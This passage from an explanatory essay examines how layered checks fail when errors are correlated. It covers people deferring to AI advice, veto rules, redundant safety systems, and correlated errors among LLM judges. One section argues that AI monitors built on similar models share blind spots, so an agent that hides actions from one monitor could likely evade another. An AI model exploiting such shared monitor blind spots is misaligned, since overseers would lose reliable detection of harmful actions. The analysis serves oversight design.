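The arithmetic also assumes that every error caught is stopped. At Kenwood High School, police came even though the central staff had caught the error.

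### How often people correct an AI that advises them

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to r in an experiment. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and the study used their most common answer.

Without help, these groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Groups that saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of those questions. Accuracy across all the questions barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it, because the groups with help did better where the model was right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss.

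Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidate answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage deference. Even so, when the model's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The researchers caution that they compared conditions but did not establish that the assistance caused the difference. There was a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with a second form of assistance that used a Google model.

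Frontline workers can also influence the hub. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a doctor and an AI model both made diagnoses. The model's answer included everything on the doctor's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hub that sees the frontline worker's conclusion before reaching its own may therefore agree too readily.

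### Either can stop, or both must agree

Now suppose the packer and colleague also each object to 5% of correct orders, again independently. The company has to decide whether one objection is enough to stop an order.

| | Either can stop an order | Both must agree to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders stopped | 88% | 42% |
| Correct orders stopped | 9.75% | 0.25% |

If 100 of 10,000 orders are wrong and either person can stop an order, 12 wrong orders go out and the depot holds about 965 correct ones. If both must agree to stop an order, 58 wrong orders go out and the depot holds about 25 correct ones.

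The two rules give different results only when the packer and colleague disagree, which happens on 46 wrong orders and about 940 correct ones. Letting either of them stop an order is better if a wrong delivery is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless delay. An unsafe flight is clearly that much worse than a delayed one, and in effect either the captain or the dispatcher can keep a plane on the ground. But somebody has to resolve every objection, and a queue can turn short delays into long ones, as happened at Waymo's remote centre.

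Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, give the general form of this trade-off. They consider projects that may be good or bad, and evaluators who sometimes reject a good one or accept a bad one. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both of two evaluators accept it. In a "polyarchy", it goes ahead if either does. If each evaluator independently accepts a given project with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is

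- p² in a hierarchy;
- p(2 − p) in a polyarchy.

The second number is always larger unless p is 0 or 1, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

If either the packer or the colleague can stop an order, the order has to pass both, so the depot is a hierarchy in this sense. Giving a local worker a veto therefore makes an organisation more hierarchical, even though it gives the worker more power.

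In a 1985 draft of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz find that a polyarchy does better when evaluators are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, if good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal. A hierarchy does better when the reverse is true. The depot's staff pass 30% or 40% of wrong orders but object to only 5% of correct ones, which favours letting either of them stop an order. But wrong orders are rare, which counts against that arrangement, so the better choice depends on what a wrong delivery costs.

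In the draft's model, evaluators also choose how strict to be. Under its assumptions, evaluators in a hierarchy are more lenient because each knows that the other also checks every project that goes ahead. So a packer who becomes less strict once a hub also checks orders may be acting sensibly. But in the model, evaluators make independent errors. If the packer and the hub tend to miss problems in the same orders, the second check is worth less than the packer thinks.

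### Why separate checks fail together

Two people can miss the same errors without influencing each other, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of the wrong orders are easy to spot and half are hard. The packer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which averages 60% as before. The colleague catches 95% and 45%, which averages 70% as before. Together they would miss 0.5% of the easy orders and 38.5% of the hard ones, so 19.5% of all wrong orders would get through instead of 12%.

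Programmers have met the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, which Amoei and colleagues summarise, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

Sometimes a single action disables every backup. In 1983 an airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had installed all three oil plugs without sealing rings. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use the case to show that duplicates protect only against faults that arise separately. They add that a backup can encourage people to take risks. Managers launched the shuttle Challenger partly because they trusted its second seal to hold if the first failed, but the first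 seal's failure caused the second to fail.

A shared source of information, such as the Kenwood video or the depot's central list, has much the same effect as those missing rings. The depot could make a check more independent by letting the second person see the original order or talk to the customer.

### Why several AI monitors may amount to little more than one

An AI company could try to get independent checks by running several monitors built on different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are. It compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face.

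When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same error, which would particularly affect accurate models. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters more for monitoring.

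Two later studies measured that directly. They convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, the panel is worth n judges. If ρ is 1, it is worth one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two AI answers in 400 cases. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but ρ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, though some items were ambiguous. If the models' errors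 were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. At the level of correlation among these nine models, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

Suppose an AI company runs two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss

0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6%.

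The second monitor would cut the misses from 10% to 6% instead of 1%. Judging answers differs from spotting a misused password, and nobody has shown that the correlation is this high for monitoring. But an agent that learned to hide something from one monitor would probably have a good chance of hiding it from a similar one.

Using a monitor from the same company as the agent may be a further weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker scored less accurate models too highly, especially those from its own company. A marker that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will accept the wrong answer.

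Adding very different models to a panel makes its errors more independent, but may reduce its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and smaller open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

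People are another source of variety. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. The people in the study answered without help, so a company would lose some of the benefit if its reviewers saw the monitor's verdict first.

### When a system needs both central and local control

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems can't avoid serious accidents, however many checks they have. The parts of these systems can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure quickly affects the next part, leaving little time to intervene. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university has only the first, because it can usually find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

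The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 combined four failures. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted, and all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. This newcomer was perhaps the most independent check in the building because they had not spent those two hours acting on the same readings.

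Tight coupling means such systems need central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to consult. But they also need local control to handle unexpected interactions, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of several small, odd failures. The entry says it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to have both, and that designers and managers usually err towards the centre.

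Researchers who studied US aircraft carriers thought they had found organisations that combined central control with local judgment. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes ships with a steep formal hierarchy that work quite differently during flight operations. Many officers change roles several times on a busy day, and authority shifts with the task and circumstances. Units settle most plans by arguing them out, and superiors give direct orders only in the rare case of deadlock. Even the lowest-ranked sailors on deck must halt flights if they see a danger, without asking permission, and the Navy doesn't punish those who turn out to be wrong.

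Aircraft carriers also use overlapping checks. Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines that stop each landing aircraft, adjusting them for its weight and speed, while up to a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987 the Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. The separate compartments help keep the teams' errors independent, but all four teams could still receive the same wrong instruction from the tower, so the Navy put additional checks there.

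Dulac and colleagues reply that this doesn't solve Perrow's dilemma, because carriers are not tightly coupled. In peacetime they can delay or divert aircraft, and their crews understand the equipment almost completely. Junior sailors can also stop a landing but can't order one. Dulac and colleagues point out that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. They also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because engineers can often simplify a system or build in more time to react, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft well apart.

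The objection is persuasive, but the sailors' one-way authority still seems worth copying where stopping is safe. A packer who holds an order for an hour does little harm, so the depot can let any packer do it and leave the centre to plan everything else. The same rule would have been dangerous during the San Francisco blackout, when stopped robotaxis blocked an ambulance. It also matters that the depot doesn't punish false alarms, because a packer who gets into trouble for holding correct orders will soon become reluctant to hold any, including wrong ones.

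### What an organisation could measure

A test of the packers' skill on old orders with known errors could also supply most of the model's numbers, if the hub processed the same orders separately. The results would give each party's catch rate and false-alarm rate when it works alone. The company would then sort the wrong orders into the four groups in the first table to count those that both parties missed.

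Amoei and colleagues propose the same kind of audit for hospitals considering an AI model. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the doctor's and model's errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7%, so shared errors are about twice as common as expected. The researchers suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the ratio of actual to expected shared errors exceeds 1.2.

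Checking such a strict limit would require a very large audit. Even a doctor and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000. Most organisations would have to accept a rougher estimate or concentrate on the errors that do the most harm.

Testing the packers and the hub separately can't show whether the packers defer to the hub when they work with it. To find out, the company has to plant wrong orders on ordinary days and intercept any that get through. If the separate tests predict that 6% will get through and 12% do, working together has doubled the misses.

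The company would have to plant many random errors to measure r, because the hub catches most of them. To detect a fall in r from 60% to 20%, it would need about 25 wrong orders that the hub misses before the change and another 25 after it. If the hub catches 85%, that means planting about 170 wrong orders each time. The company could plant fewer by using only errors that the hub has missed before, though packers may find those easier or harder to catch than errors nobody has discovered yet.

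Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the accuracy of each AI monitor on a panel and the mistakes the monitors share. A company would need to repeat these tests after every major update, because a new model may catch more errors overall but miss more of the errors that the company's staff also miss.
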